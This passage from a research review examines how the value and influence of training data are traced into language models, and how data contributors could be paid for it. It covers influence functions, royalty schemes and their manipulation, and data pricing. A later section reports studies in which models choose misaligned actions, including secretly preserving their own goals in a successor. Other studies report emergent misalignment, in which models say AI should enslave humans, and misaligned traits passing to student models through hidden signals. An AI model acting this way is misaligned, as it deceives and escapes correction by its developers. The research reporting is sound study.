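To check the change on another set of facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 per cent with the usual loss and by 40 per cent with log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 to 46 per cent when they made both changes.

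These large improvements show that tracing can do better than the poor results of 2024. But every answer in the invented tests was a single token, and the model learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining. Counting ten tokens worked well for the invented functions, but the rules for sorting vehicles needed more. Yu and colleagues could see which number worked because they knew the right documents in advance. A company paying royalties would not know them, and the number it chose would change who got paid.

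### Why some error remains

Part of the remaining error comes from assumptions that don't hold for language models. The formula assumes that the average loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. A language model's loss is much more irregular, and developers stop training before it settles. Researchers can adjust the Hessian so that the calculation still works, but Dai and colleagues explain that the result then describes how the finished model would respond if a sentence were given more weight, not what a model trained without that sentence would have done.

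Other methods avoid the bowl assumption by following the training run step by step, as the one-run version of the Shapley value does. They have to follow it correctly, but Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assumed a simple rule for updating the parameters, whereas developers almost always use a more complicated one called AdamW. The researchers compared estimated effects with the results of retraining, using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the training examples in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

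| Model and size of each training step | Assuming the simple rule | Using AdamW's rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest steps | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, largest steps | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, smallest steps | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, largest steps | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Correcting the rule roughly doubled the accuracy in most of these cases. The remaining error grows with the size of the training steps and the amount of training that follows a text, because each step adds a small mistake. A post used early in a long training run is therefore harder to value than one used near the end.

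Chance causes another kind of error, which no formula can remove. Training starts from random values and takes the texts in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose this variation is 1,000 times as large as the effect of the nurse's posts. Averaging over many runs divides the variation by the square root of their number, so it would take about a million runs just to bring it down to the size of her effect. For most diffuse contributors, the exact leave-one-out effect is too expensive to measure, so it is very hard to show whether an estimate is right.

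Scores for single texts also don't show the combined effect of removing several. In the one-number model, removing the 4 raises θ by 0.5 and removing the 9 lowers it by 2, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 1.5. But only the 2 would remain, so θ would fall by 3. The influence formula can't account for this, because it always scores a group as the sum of its members' scores, which here is −1.

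Duplicates are the extreme case. Each of the two boiler writers has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but losing both would cost the developer $70 of the $100.

A developer could avoid many of these problems by training a small model with and without everything from the nurse's forum and comparing the two, which doesn't require influence functions. Dai and colleagues cite research suggesting that data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, so the result might hold for the full-sized model. The forum's members would then have a figure to bargain with, but they wouldn't know how much the nurse had contributed to it.

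## Can attribution scores set pay when the payer controls the model?

So far, the errors in attribution scores have been unintentional. Once the scores determine how much a company pays, the company has a reason to want them lower, and it can influence them through how it trains the model. An outside auditor could recalculate every score correctly and still get figures that the company had lowered.

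### Learning a book better and paying less for it

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested this at Dartmouth College under rules that favour authors. An independent auditor holds the real texts, examines the same model that customers use, and calculates the scores. The company can't alter the texts, swap in another model, or see any scores. It can only choose how to continue training the model before releasing it.

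The researchers trained a model with about 11 million parameters on the 20 most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. They treated 15 of the books as ones the company had to pay for and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The model continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the researchers divided the payment equally among the 1,000 training passages with the highest scores. The 15 paid books' share was 72 cents of each dollar, which seems about right, since they made up three-quarters of the books and supplied three-quarters of the excerpts.

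In one version, the company then trained the model further on the authors' books, as a developer might do to get more out of text it had paid for. In two others, it also made the model unlearn the free books by adjusting it to predict them less well. The auditor used two gradient-based methods, TRAK and LoGra.

| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Next-token accuracy on authors' text | Judge picked the right book |
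|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| On authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, plus mild unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, plus stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

With stronger unlearning, the worst-affected author's share under TRAK fell from about 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained a model on the *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*, then trained it further on *Star Wars* while it unlearned Shakespeare. The model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10.

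The authors lost money because the usual formula gives little credit to words that a model already predicts confidently, as Yu and colleagues also found. A token's weight depends largely on 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose that a paid passage and a free passage are equally relevant to an output, and that the model starts by giving the right token in each a 50 per cent chance:

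- both passages at the start: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- paid passage after further training, at 90 per cent: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- free passage after unlearning, at 10 per cent: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The free passage now has nine times the weight of the paid one. Only the top 1,000 passages earn anything, so free passages push paid ones off the list.

The largest pay cut is less alarming than it looks, because the company was supposed to keep the value of the authors' work while paying less for it, and the model became much worse at predicting passages from their books that it had not trained on. Keating and colleagues suspect that it had fitted its training passages too closely. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only had to choose which of 20 titles a continuation sounded like, and even a clumsy imitation can be easy to recognise. A real company would also lose a lot if its model unlearned free text such as Wikipedia.

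The smaller cut is more troubling because a company could cause it without meaning to underpay anyone. Further training on the authors' books, which a company might do for ordinary reasons, cut their income by 7 to 9 per cent. Accuracy on their text fell even with this smaller cut. The model was also tiny and predicted one character at a time, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and they don't argue that every scheme of this kind must fail.

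Contributors can exploit the same weakness. Keating and colleagues cite earlier research in which contributors raised their payments by supplying examples that the model predicted poorly. A writer paid this way would have a reason to submit such text.

### Asking sellers what their data costs them

Sellers can manipulate payments even if the scores are accurate. A forum that sells its archive has costs that only it knows, such as preparing the files and risking its members' privacy. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market in which each seller reports a cost and a platform uses the reports to decide how much data to take from each. In a simulation with three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

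Exaggerating works because the platform responds by taking less data from that seller and more from the others. Her payment falls by less than her costs do because it depends on the value of the whole model, so she gets some credit for the data the platform buys from others to replace hers.

The remedy is to use a seller's report to determine whether she sells, but not how much she gets if she does. Suppose a developer needs one archive on dementia care, which is worth $100,000 to it, and either of two would do equally well. Selling would cost the nurse's forum $40,000 and a hospital charity $60,000. If both report their true costs, the platform buys the forum's archive for $60,000, the most the forum could have asked without losing the sale. The forum would get the same amount if it reported $50,000 and nothing if it reported $70,000, so it has no reason to lie.

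Fan and colleagues adapt two established rules that work this way:

- The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment* is the difference a seller makes to everyone else: $100,000 with the forum, minus the $40,000 left after paying the charity's costs without it = $60,000.
- The *Myerson payment* is the seller's reported cost plus an amount for all the higher costs at which she would still have sold: $40,000 + $20,000 = $60,000.

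Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest and covers their costs. The two rules can differ when the platform's choices are restricted, for example when the proportions of a training mixture must add up to 100 per cent.

These proofs assume that everyone knows what the data is worth to the developer. In practice only the developer knows, and it has a reason to understate it. Fan and colleagues prove that when buyers and sellers both have private information, no payment rule can keep everyone honest, leave nobody worse off, avoid outside subsidies and always choose the most beneficial trades. But *Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations* proves that simple rules can still capture a fixed fraction of the possible gains.

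Truthful pricing has an advantage for consent because sellers are first asked to report their costs. The formulas treat an absent seller as reporting an infinite cost. If the members of the nurse's forum objected to an insurer's plans, they could name a price so high that the insurer would never pay it. But this only works before the data changes hands. It also does little for people whose text is easy to replace, because competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the next supplier. A thousand people with the same boiler advice would compete with each other and with any web page that a company could copy for free.

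### Royalties for musicians

Much of the commercial interest in paying by attribution comes from music. Keating and colleagues list two attribution firms, Sureel and Soundverse, and two collecting societies among the supporters of this approach. Sweden's STIM launched an AI licence for music in September 2025, and Canada's SOCAN announced in July 2026 that it would work with the firm Musical AI on attribution and payment. These organisations may not use TRAK or LoGra, so the results from the 20 books don't show how easily a company could manipulate their systems.

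Most existing music payments depend on simpler measures. ASCAP and BMI sell blanket licences for a fixed fee, and Spotify divides money according to stream counts. Counting streams is much easier than measuring an artist's influence on a song a model generated.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether attribution is accurate enough for royalties. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sound, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue, and compared how well the models predicted 200 clips that the full model had generated. In 97.6 per cent of the 4,400 artist-clip pairs, the model trained without the artist predicted the clip less well than the full model did. The catalogues therefore mattered, but the question was whether an attribution method could measure how much.

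Two methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK, estimated artists' contributions poorly. For most of the 22 artists, the researchers couldn't distinguish the correlation between estimated and actual contribution from zero. EK-FAC tended to give six artists higher scores on clips they had influenced less, and D-TRAK did the same for three. The two methods ranked the artists with about equal accuracy, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of more than a thousand. A royalty tied directly to the score would therefore depend heavily on which method the company chose.

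Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on such a score. Musicians usually prefer a steady income, so the royalty rate should fall when the score is noisy or the artist dislikes risk:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Informativeness is normally between 0, for a useless score, and 1, for a perfect one. With a risk aversion of 2, which the researchers use as a typical value, the rates would be:

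- perfect score: 1 ÷ 2 = 50 per cent of the revenue attributed to the artist
- median artist in the experiment: about 0.048 ÷ 2 = 2.4 per cent

At most one of the 22 artists, a classical musician with 31 tracks, had a score accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. A fixed fee would still make up the rest of her pay. In a second test, on a model that writes melodies and harmonies, none of the 100 artists had a score that accurate. Compared with having no scores, the two methods for audio delivered about a tenth of the benefit of perfect attribution. Reaching half would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

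Some of the mismatch may be chance, because the researchers trained only one model without each artist's tracks. But the test was easier than one on a web corpus would be. The average artist supplied about one in 22 of the fine-tuning tracks, and a forum user's share of a web corpus is millions of times smaller.

Better scores might not lead to royalties. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their basic model, a company that cares only about profit will offer a fixed fee however accurate its scores are, because it would have to pay artists extra to accept an unpredictable income. Royalties make sense only if somebody, such as a regulator, wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake. Competition doesn't reliably improve the scores, since a company with worse attribution than its rival gains nothing from improving it until it overtakes the rival.

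### Pricing a whole category of text

If scores for individuals are too noisy, a company could price large groups of texts instead. Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that developers already produce the necessary figures whenever they train a model. One is the *data mixture*, the proportions in which they combine journalism, code, forum posts and other sources. The other is a set of *scaling laws*, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. The scaling laws would determine how much money goes to data, and the mixture would determine how that money is divided among the sources.

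Standard economic theory would pay for all the data at the value of its last unit. In the earlier example, where a model's value grows as N^0.1, that comes to a tenth of the total, so a model worth $10 billion would produce a fund of $1 billion. If training used 15 trillion tokens, the fund could be divided like this:

- journalism: 150 billion tokens, each used four times = 4 per cent of the mixture, or $40 million
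- forum posts: 3 trillion tokens, each used once = 20 per cent of the mixture, or $200 million

Journalism would earn about $267 per million tokens of original text, and forum posts about $67. Someone who had written 20,000 words of posts would still get less than two dollars, but her payment wouldn't depend on a noisy estimate of her own influence.

There is a good argument for using the proportions as prices. A developer with room for a fixed number of tokens will keep swapping one source for another until no swap improves the model. At that point, the last token from each source is worth the same, so it makes sense to pay the same for every token. But the last token can be worth much less than the source as a whole, just as a baker who uses far more flour than yeast might gain nothing by swapping a gram of one for the other, but still needs yeast for the bread to rise.

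A source's value also depends on the data it is combined with. Hamidieh (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated how much data sources increase each other's value in training, then trained models on the mixtures predicted to be best and worst. The models ranked as predicted. A medical archive might therefore be worth more to a developer that also has good scientific papers, and the archive's proportion of the training mixture wouldn't show who deserved credit for the combined benefit.

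*LinMix* (2026) shows that if the effects of texts add up, a category's score is proportional to the average value of its texts, plus a constant that is the same for every category. So an experiment with mixtures can show that journalism is worth more than forum posts, but not what either is worth in total, which is why Weyl and Castro Fernandez also need scaling laws. As the categories get smaller, their scores become scores for individual texts, with the same problems.

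The scaling laws are also open to dispute. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two kinds. In one, the mixture changes only the lowest error a model can reach. In the other, it also changes how quickly the model improves with more data. The two could give different values for the same archive. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the best mixture depends on what the developer wants the model to do and how much computing power it has. An insurer that wanted to reject more claims would choose a different mixture from a hospital, and the prices would reflect the insurer's aims.

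Still, a company would find it harder to cheat with a mixture than with an attribution score. To pay less for journalism, it would have to use less journalism, which would probably make its model worse. It could more easily change the categories, for instance by filing newspaper articles under general web pages or training on AI-written summaries of them. An auditor would need to see how the company had sorted its data as well as the final proportions.

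### Splitting a group to earn more

The Shapley value can also divide money between groups by treating each one as a single player. But *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner can often earn more by splitting its data among several companies, a tactic the paper calls the *shell company attack*.

Suppose that publishers A and B each own two equally good blocks of text, and that a model trained on one, two, three or four blocks earns $60, $84, $95 or $100. With two players, each publisher gets $50. Then B divides its text between two subsidiaries. A's share becomes the average of what it adds in each position:

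- joining first: $84
- joining second, after one subsidiary: $95 − $60 = $35
- joining last: $100 − $84 = $16
- average: $135 ÷ 3 = $45

B's subsidiaries get the other $55, although nobody has written anything new. Splitting into smaller groups helps because early arrivals get most of the credit when the value of extra data is levelling off, and B now has two chances to arrive early. A could win back the $5 by splitting its text too, but then everybody has a reason to split.

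The payer could do the same if its own text counted as a player. If B were the developer and held public-domain books, it could list them as two collections and cut A's payment by a tenth.

Lee and colleagues propose paying each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. In the example, each block earns $25, so A and B get $50 each however they organise their companies. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and makes a group's payment independent of how other people divide their data. They also found a faster way to estimate the sum, but the number of models a developer would need to train still grows at least as fast as the number of texts, so the method is infeasible for a web corpus.

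Sellers can also collect extra shares by submitting duplicates. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) describes a version of the Shapley value that counts original data before copies and gives exact duplicates nothing. This is fair to an author whose work was copied, but harder on the two boiler writers, who reached the same advice independently, because whoever posted second could get nothing.

Payment by mixture avoids the splitting problem, because two halves of an archive earn the same as the whole. But group size still matters, because a single price for a broad category averages its good and bad members. Zhang and colleagues predict that when a music company offers every artist the same contract, the artists with the best alternatives, who are often the most distinctive, leave first. A specialist newsletter could likewise reject the standard price for journalism and sell its archive directly,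 while forum users with no other buyer would stay.

### What contributors can check

A musician whose contract bases royalties on attribution scores can't recalculate the scores herself, because methods such as EK-FAC need the model's parameters, which companies usually keep secret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an auditor or a collecting society could check the scores for her. They argue that if she misjudges how well the company can measure her contribution, she may put too much work into the arrangement or leave one that would have suited her.

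The experiment with the 20 books shows that checking the scores isn't enough, because the writers lost money even though the auditor had the right texts, the right model and an honest calculation. An auditor would also need to know how the company trained the model after receiving the texts, and could compare the scores before and after each round of training. Contributors would have to trust the auditor to notice a change that the company could justify on ordinary technical grounds.

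When the company controls the model behind the scores, it is hard for a contributor to give informed consent to the payment terms. She can weigh a fixed fee before she signs, but she learns the amount of a score-based royalty only after the company has trained on her work, and she can't tell whether a small payment reflects a small contribution. She could still give informed permission for the use itself, if the company explained it and she didn't mind what it paid.

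Group prices are easier to check, because an auditor can compare a few proportions with the company's records. But negotiating a price for "forum posts" requires deciding who may sell them, and at present the seller is usually the platform. A single price for the category would also give the nurse's advice about dementia the same rate as jokes and arguments about football, and she couldn't ask for a different rate by herself.

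A group of forum writers has an advantage over a single writer, because a developer can measure what the group's text adds and so has reason to take seriously a threat to withdraw it. But if the forum's owner negotiates, only the owner can make that threat, and the owner may prefer to take the money.

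## Can anyone trace how people's values shape a model's behaviour?

Payment schemes put a price on how much a text improves a model, but they don't measure which attitudes the model picked up from it. The nurse's posts about dementia contain practical advice, but they also convey attitudes, such as that it is better to walk with a confused person than to lock the door. A model could learn that attitude along with the advice, from her or from thousands of other people.

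Attitudes can enter a model during pretraining or post-training. Developers also train models on text from other models, which can pass on traits without anyone noticing.

### What the web says about AI

Researchers can test whether pretraining shapes a model's dispositions by changing what the training text says about one subject. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text without the documents that a blocklist flagged as being about AI, about 9 per cent of the total. The other two learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens and showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

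The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the *misaligned* action, the one that goes against what people intend. The extra documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

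| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without the flagged documents | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that what people write about a subject can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. The benefit of the positive documents also lasted. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The evidence that negative writing causes harm is weaker. The documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on the textbook questions, and after post-training the model trained on them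 did better than the ordinary one. The models were also small, and how a model chooses between two written options may not predict how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

The blocklist covered fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A novelist may invent such a character as a warning, yet her book could make a model slightly more likely to behave like the villain. So people can influence a model without passing on their values to it.

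The experiment also shows how easily a developer can override the public's influence on a model. Adding 1 per cent of AI-written text changed the model's choices more than removing almost everything people had written about AI. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training a model on descriptions of AI users also affects how it trusts and cooperates.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for a similar link in politics. They used AI models to label samples of the training text behind three families of open models, then asked the open models about 239 statements from voting advice apps in seven European countries. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy areas, the stances in the text and the stances in the models' answers had an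 average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum.

This is weaker evidence than the AI experiment because nobody changed the text to see whether the answers would change. The pretraining datasets were also so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well. Even if the text did cause the stances, they would depend on the balance of an enormous number of documents, which one blogger could hardly shift.

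### A few thousand examples

Post-training uses far less text, so each example can count for more. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also started to say that AI should enslave humans and to give violent advice in response to harmless questions. About 20 per cent of its answers to a set of non-coding questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

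Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not happen when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it to be insecure, for instance to teach a class. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions. Somebody paid to write coding examples could change how a model talks about people, even if none of the examples are about people.

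Developers also deliberately use post-training to give models opinions and manners, and how they train affects whose opinions the models express. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models on sets of examples that mixed the two groups' answers in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent.

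When the models answered without reasoning first, they exaggerated the majority view on questions that the training had covered. If 70 per cent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model would typically side with Democrats on more than 70 per cent of the questions where it agreed with either group. Reasoning first brought the models' answers much closer to the proportions in the examples. On questions that the training had not covered, their opinions moved in the same direction but by less.

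The training method mattered more than the model or the subject. The exaggeration was weakest when the last training stage scored several answers the model had written itself, and stronger when that stage taught the model to prefer one supplied answer over another. Two developers could therefore start with the same opinions from the same annotators and end up with models that exaggerate them to different degrees. Liu and colleagues represented each group by its majority answer, so a Republican who disagreed with most Republicans on a question had no influence on the result.

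Written rules can concentrate influence even further. In a method called constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and has an AI model judge answers against them, so a few authors can affect millions of conversations.

Researchers can sometimes tell which training stage a habit came from without tracing any particular document. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in training data. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older pretraining corpus, but it appears thousands of times per billion tokens in two post-training datasets. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares five families of models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models already gave a claim more or less weight depending on who made it. Post-training added the habit of abandoning an answer when the user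 objects, so chatbots that give in too easily probably did not learn to do so from forum users' posts.

### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train a model, the *student*, on text written by another model, the *teacher*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher to prefer owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed any output that broke the format and trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

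Researchers call this *subliminal learning*, and it also works with worse traits. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems instead, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, the figure was about 8 per cent. It was below 1 per cent for students of teachers that were not misaligned.

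Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when teacher and student had started from the same model, or from closely matched ones. But Liu and colleagues found that teachers built on Meta's Llama could pass political and religious leanings to students from two other model families through their answers to 5,000 ordinary reasoning, knowledge or maths questions. The findings may be compatible, because Cloud and colleagues tested transfer between families of language models with number sequences, and full answers to questions probably give a student more to copy.

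It is hard to say whose values a student model inherits. The owl preference came from an instruction the researchers wrote, but tracing it through the student's training data would lead only to lists of numbers. A commercial teacher's traits would come from its own pretraining and post-training, and so partly from writers and annotators whose names appear nowhere in the student's data. Even if a forum user persuaded a developer to leave out her posts, they could still affect the developer's model through a teacher that had learned from them.

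### Tracing a trait back to examples

Influence functions have to start from a particular output, which makes them awkward for tracing a trait, because any one answer contains many other things. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, because they matched its incidental details rather than its violence.

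Kowal and colleagues instead estimate which training examples pushed a model towards a trait such as malice. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the trait. Their method, *concept influence*, replaces the output in the influence formula with the strength of the trait. For the revenge answer, it identified examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. In tests on four datasets that were half harmful and half harmless, removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

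They also tried this kind of filtering on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The best filter measured how strongly each text activated the malice direction. Training on the 5 per cent of the data that it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with a malice score of 0.8.

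That result is useful to a developer, but the volunteers may see it differently, since the filter would discard 95 per cent of the data. The researchers choose the trait, much as the payer chooses v in a Shapley calculation. A hospital company that filtered out "hostility to doctors" might also remove the nurse's complaints about how wards treat people with dementia.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also look at the model's internal state. Their method, *representation gradient tracing*, combines the model's state at the end of a question with the correction that state would need to produce the first word of the answer. They compare this combination for a bad answer with the one for each training example. To test the method, they hid a small number of harmful examples among many ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Of the 100 examples the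 method ranked highest, 98 to 100 were harmful, compared with 6 to 23 for standard influence functions and 43 to 56 for the best existing method.

The score is close to perfect, but the task suited the method because a harmful answer stands out among ordinary ones. The score also measured only how many hidden examples the method found, not the effect of removing them. Mild impatience with old people, scattered through millions of pages, would be much harder to find.

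Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a dataset with no such contrast. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to nearly 55 per cent. The scores therefore reflect real differences between examples. But about 300 examples produced roughly the full effect, so almost any single example could be left out with little change. The ranking also changed from one model to another, and the researchers could not explain why some examples had more influence.

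In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared ways of using influence scores to change how often four models admit that a question has no known answer. They took the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that scored highest or lowest for this habit. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers worked much better. The models declined to guess more often when the new answers did so, and less often when the new answers guessed. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had less effect.

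Influence scores were good at finding where new text would change the model, but poor at showing what the model would lose if existing text were removed. A contributor who had her influential answer deleted might not change the model at all, even though the developer could change it a good deal by rewriting that answer.

Outsiders can rarely do this kind of tracing on a commercial model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 models from 17 families, points out that a company can release a model's parameters without giving access to its training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models from different parts of the world and describes a similar difficulty. A developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders can hardly separate these causes.

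### Concentrated and shared influence

These results suggest that tracing works best when a model learns something from only a few texts. Suppose a retired engineer has written the only guide to repairing a rare 1950s tractor. A good tracing method has a fair chance of finding her guide if it is in the training data, and a chatbot probably won't be able to explain the repair if she keeps it out. The same can be true of a style that only one person writes in.

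Widely shared values are hard to trace to any one text. Nurses, relatives, charities and novelists have all written that people with dementia deserve patience, and a model would learn this even without any one of these sources. So methods that look for the effect of a single text will find almost nothing. Paraphrases caused a similar problem in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

Toxic language shows how hard it is to remove something from a model when many people have written it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues on a small model. Dropping the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most. Dropping half the documents reduced it by a third and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers did much better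 by penalising particular words, about 2 per cent of the total, during training. Only developers can use that method, because contributors don't control training and can only withhold documents.

But some facts appear everywhere and some attitudes come mostly from one source, so the line between facts and values doesn't reliably separate shared influence from concentrated influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.6 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large open corpus closely matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the figure was 24 per cent. When they trained an open model further on only 6,400 such documents, it gave a more favourable answer about Chinese politics than the original model in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons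 in Chinese. Training on these documents alone probably had more effect than scattering them through a web corpus would. Still, the state has a large influence because it coordinates the 3.1 million matching documents, even though the effect of each one is negligible.

Emergent misalignment is a similar exception. In the GPT-4o experiment, a general attitude, contempt for human beings, came from one small dataset, and whoever supplied that dataset could have prevented it.

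A model's ability to imitate a distinctive style doesn't always depend on one person's data. A famous novelist who keeps all her books out of a corpus can't also keep out the reviews that quote her, the parodies, or the fan fiction by readers who write like her. Her refusal could have less effect than that of an obscure novelist whose style nobody has copied.

Whether refusing to provide data would change a model depends on how many independent sources teach the same thing, and whether one person or organisation controls them. For most scattered contributors, there are many sources and nobody controls them all, so only a large group could change the model by refusing.

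Small groups with unusual views face a dilemma. Suppose a religious minority supplies a tenth of the opinions in a post-training set. If the model over-represents the majority's views, it will express the minority's views less than a tenth of the time. The group could measurably change the model by withdrawing its data, but its views would then disappear almost completely from the model's answers.

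### Small effects, large effects and permission

A developer may still need to ask people before using their text, even if that text has no measurable effect on the model. Medical researchers normally have to ask each patient in a study of 100,000, although leaving one out would hardly ever change the result. Each patient has a claim to be asked because of what the researchers want to do with her blood or records, however little she affects their findings.

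In medicine, ethics committees sometimes let researchers use existing records without consent when the risk to patients is minimal and asking everyone would be impractical. A developer could make a serious argument that web text is similar, but it would depend on the risk to contributors and how hard they are to reach, and a tracing score measures neither. A post in which someone describes their own illness may be useless to a model and still embarrass them if the model repeats it. Medical researchers also can't grant themselves the exception.

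A measurable effect doesn't create permission either. Matlin and colleagues, who want developers to use tracing to choose training data, write that "empirical contribution never confers permission to train on contested data." If a perfect method showed that a chatbot's tractor advice came entirely from the engineer's guide, she would have a strong case for payment and something to bargain with. But the result would not show that she had agreed to its use, and it would come too late to help her decide.

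The limits of tracing affect what informed consent can include. Nobody can tell the nurse which attitudes a model will learn from her posts, since even the researchers who studied bad advice could not explain their results. A developer can still tell her what the model is for and who will use it, and promise not to use her posts for anything else. She can agree to those terms, as the organ donor does.

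Training only on the text of people who agree could also change a model's values, because those people may differ from the ones who refuse. Many people who distrust AI companies would refuse, and so might people who care a great deal about privacy. Governments and advertisers that want to influence chatbots would gladly agree. Developers could respect every refusal and still produce a model that makes the refusers' views look rarer than they are.

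## Can a contributor refuse, or withdraw later?

A developer can respect a refusal only if contributors have a way to make one. They can try to refuse when software collects their work, when a company offers something in return for it, after a model has trained on it, and when a customer's request to the model draws on it. Refusing early is easiest for everyone, but contributors know least at that point about what they are refusing.

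### Telling crawlers to keep out

A website's operator can use a robots.txt file, a convention that dates from 1994, to tell particular crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which parts of the site they should avoid. These rules apply to a crawler regardless of how the copied pages will be used. If a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI models, a site that blocks the crawler may also disappear from the search results.

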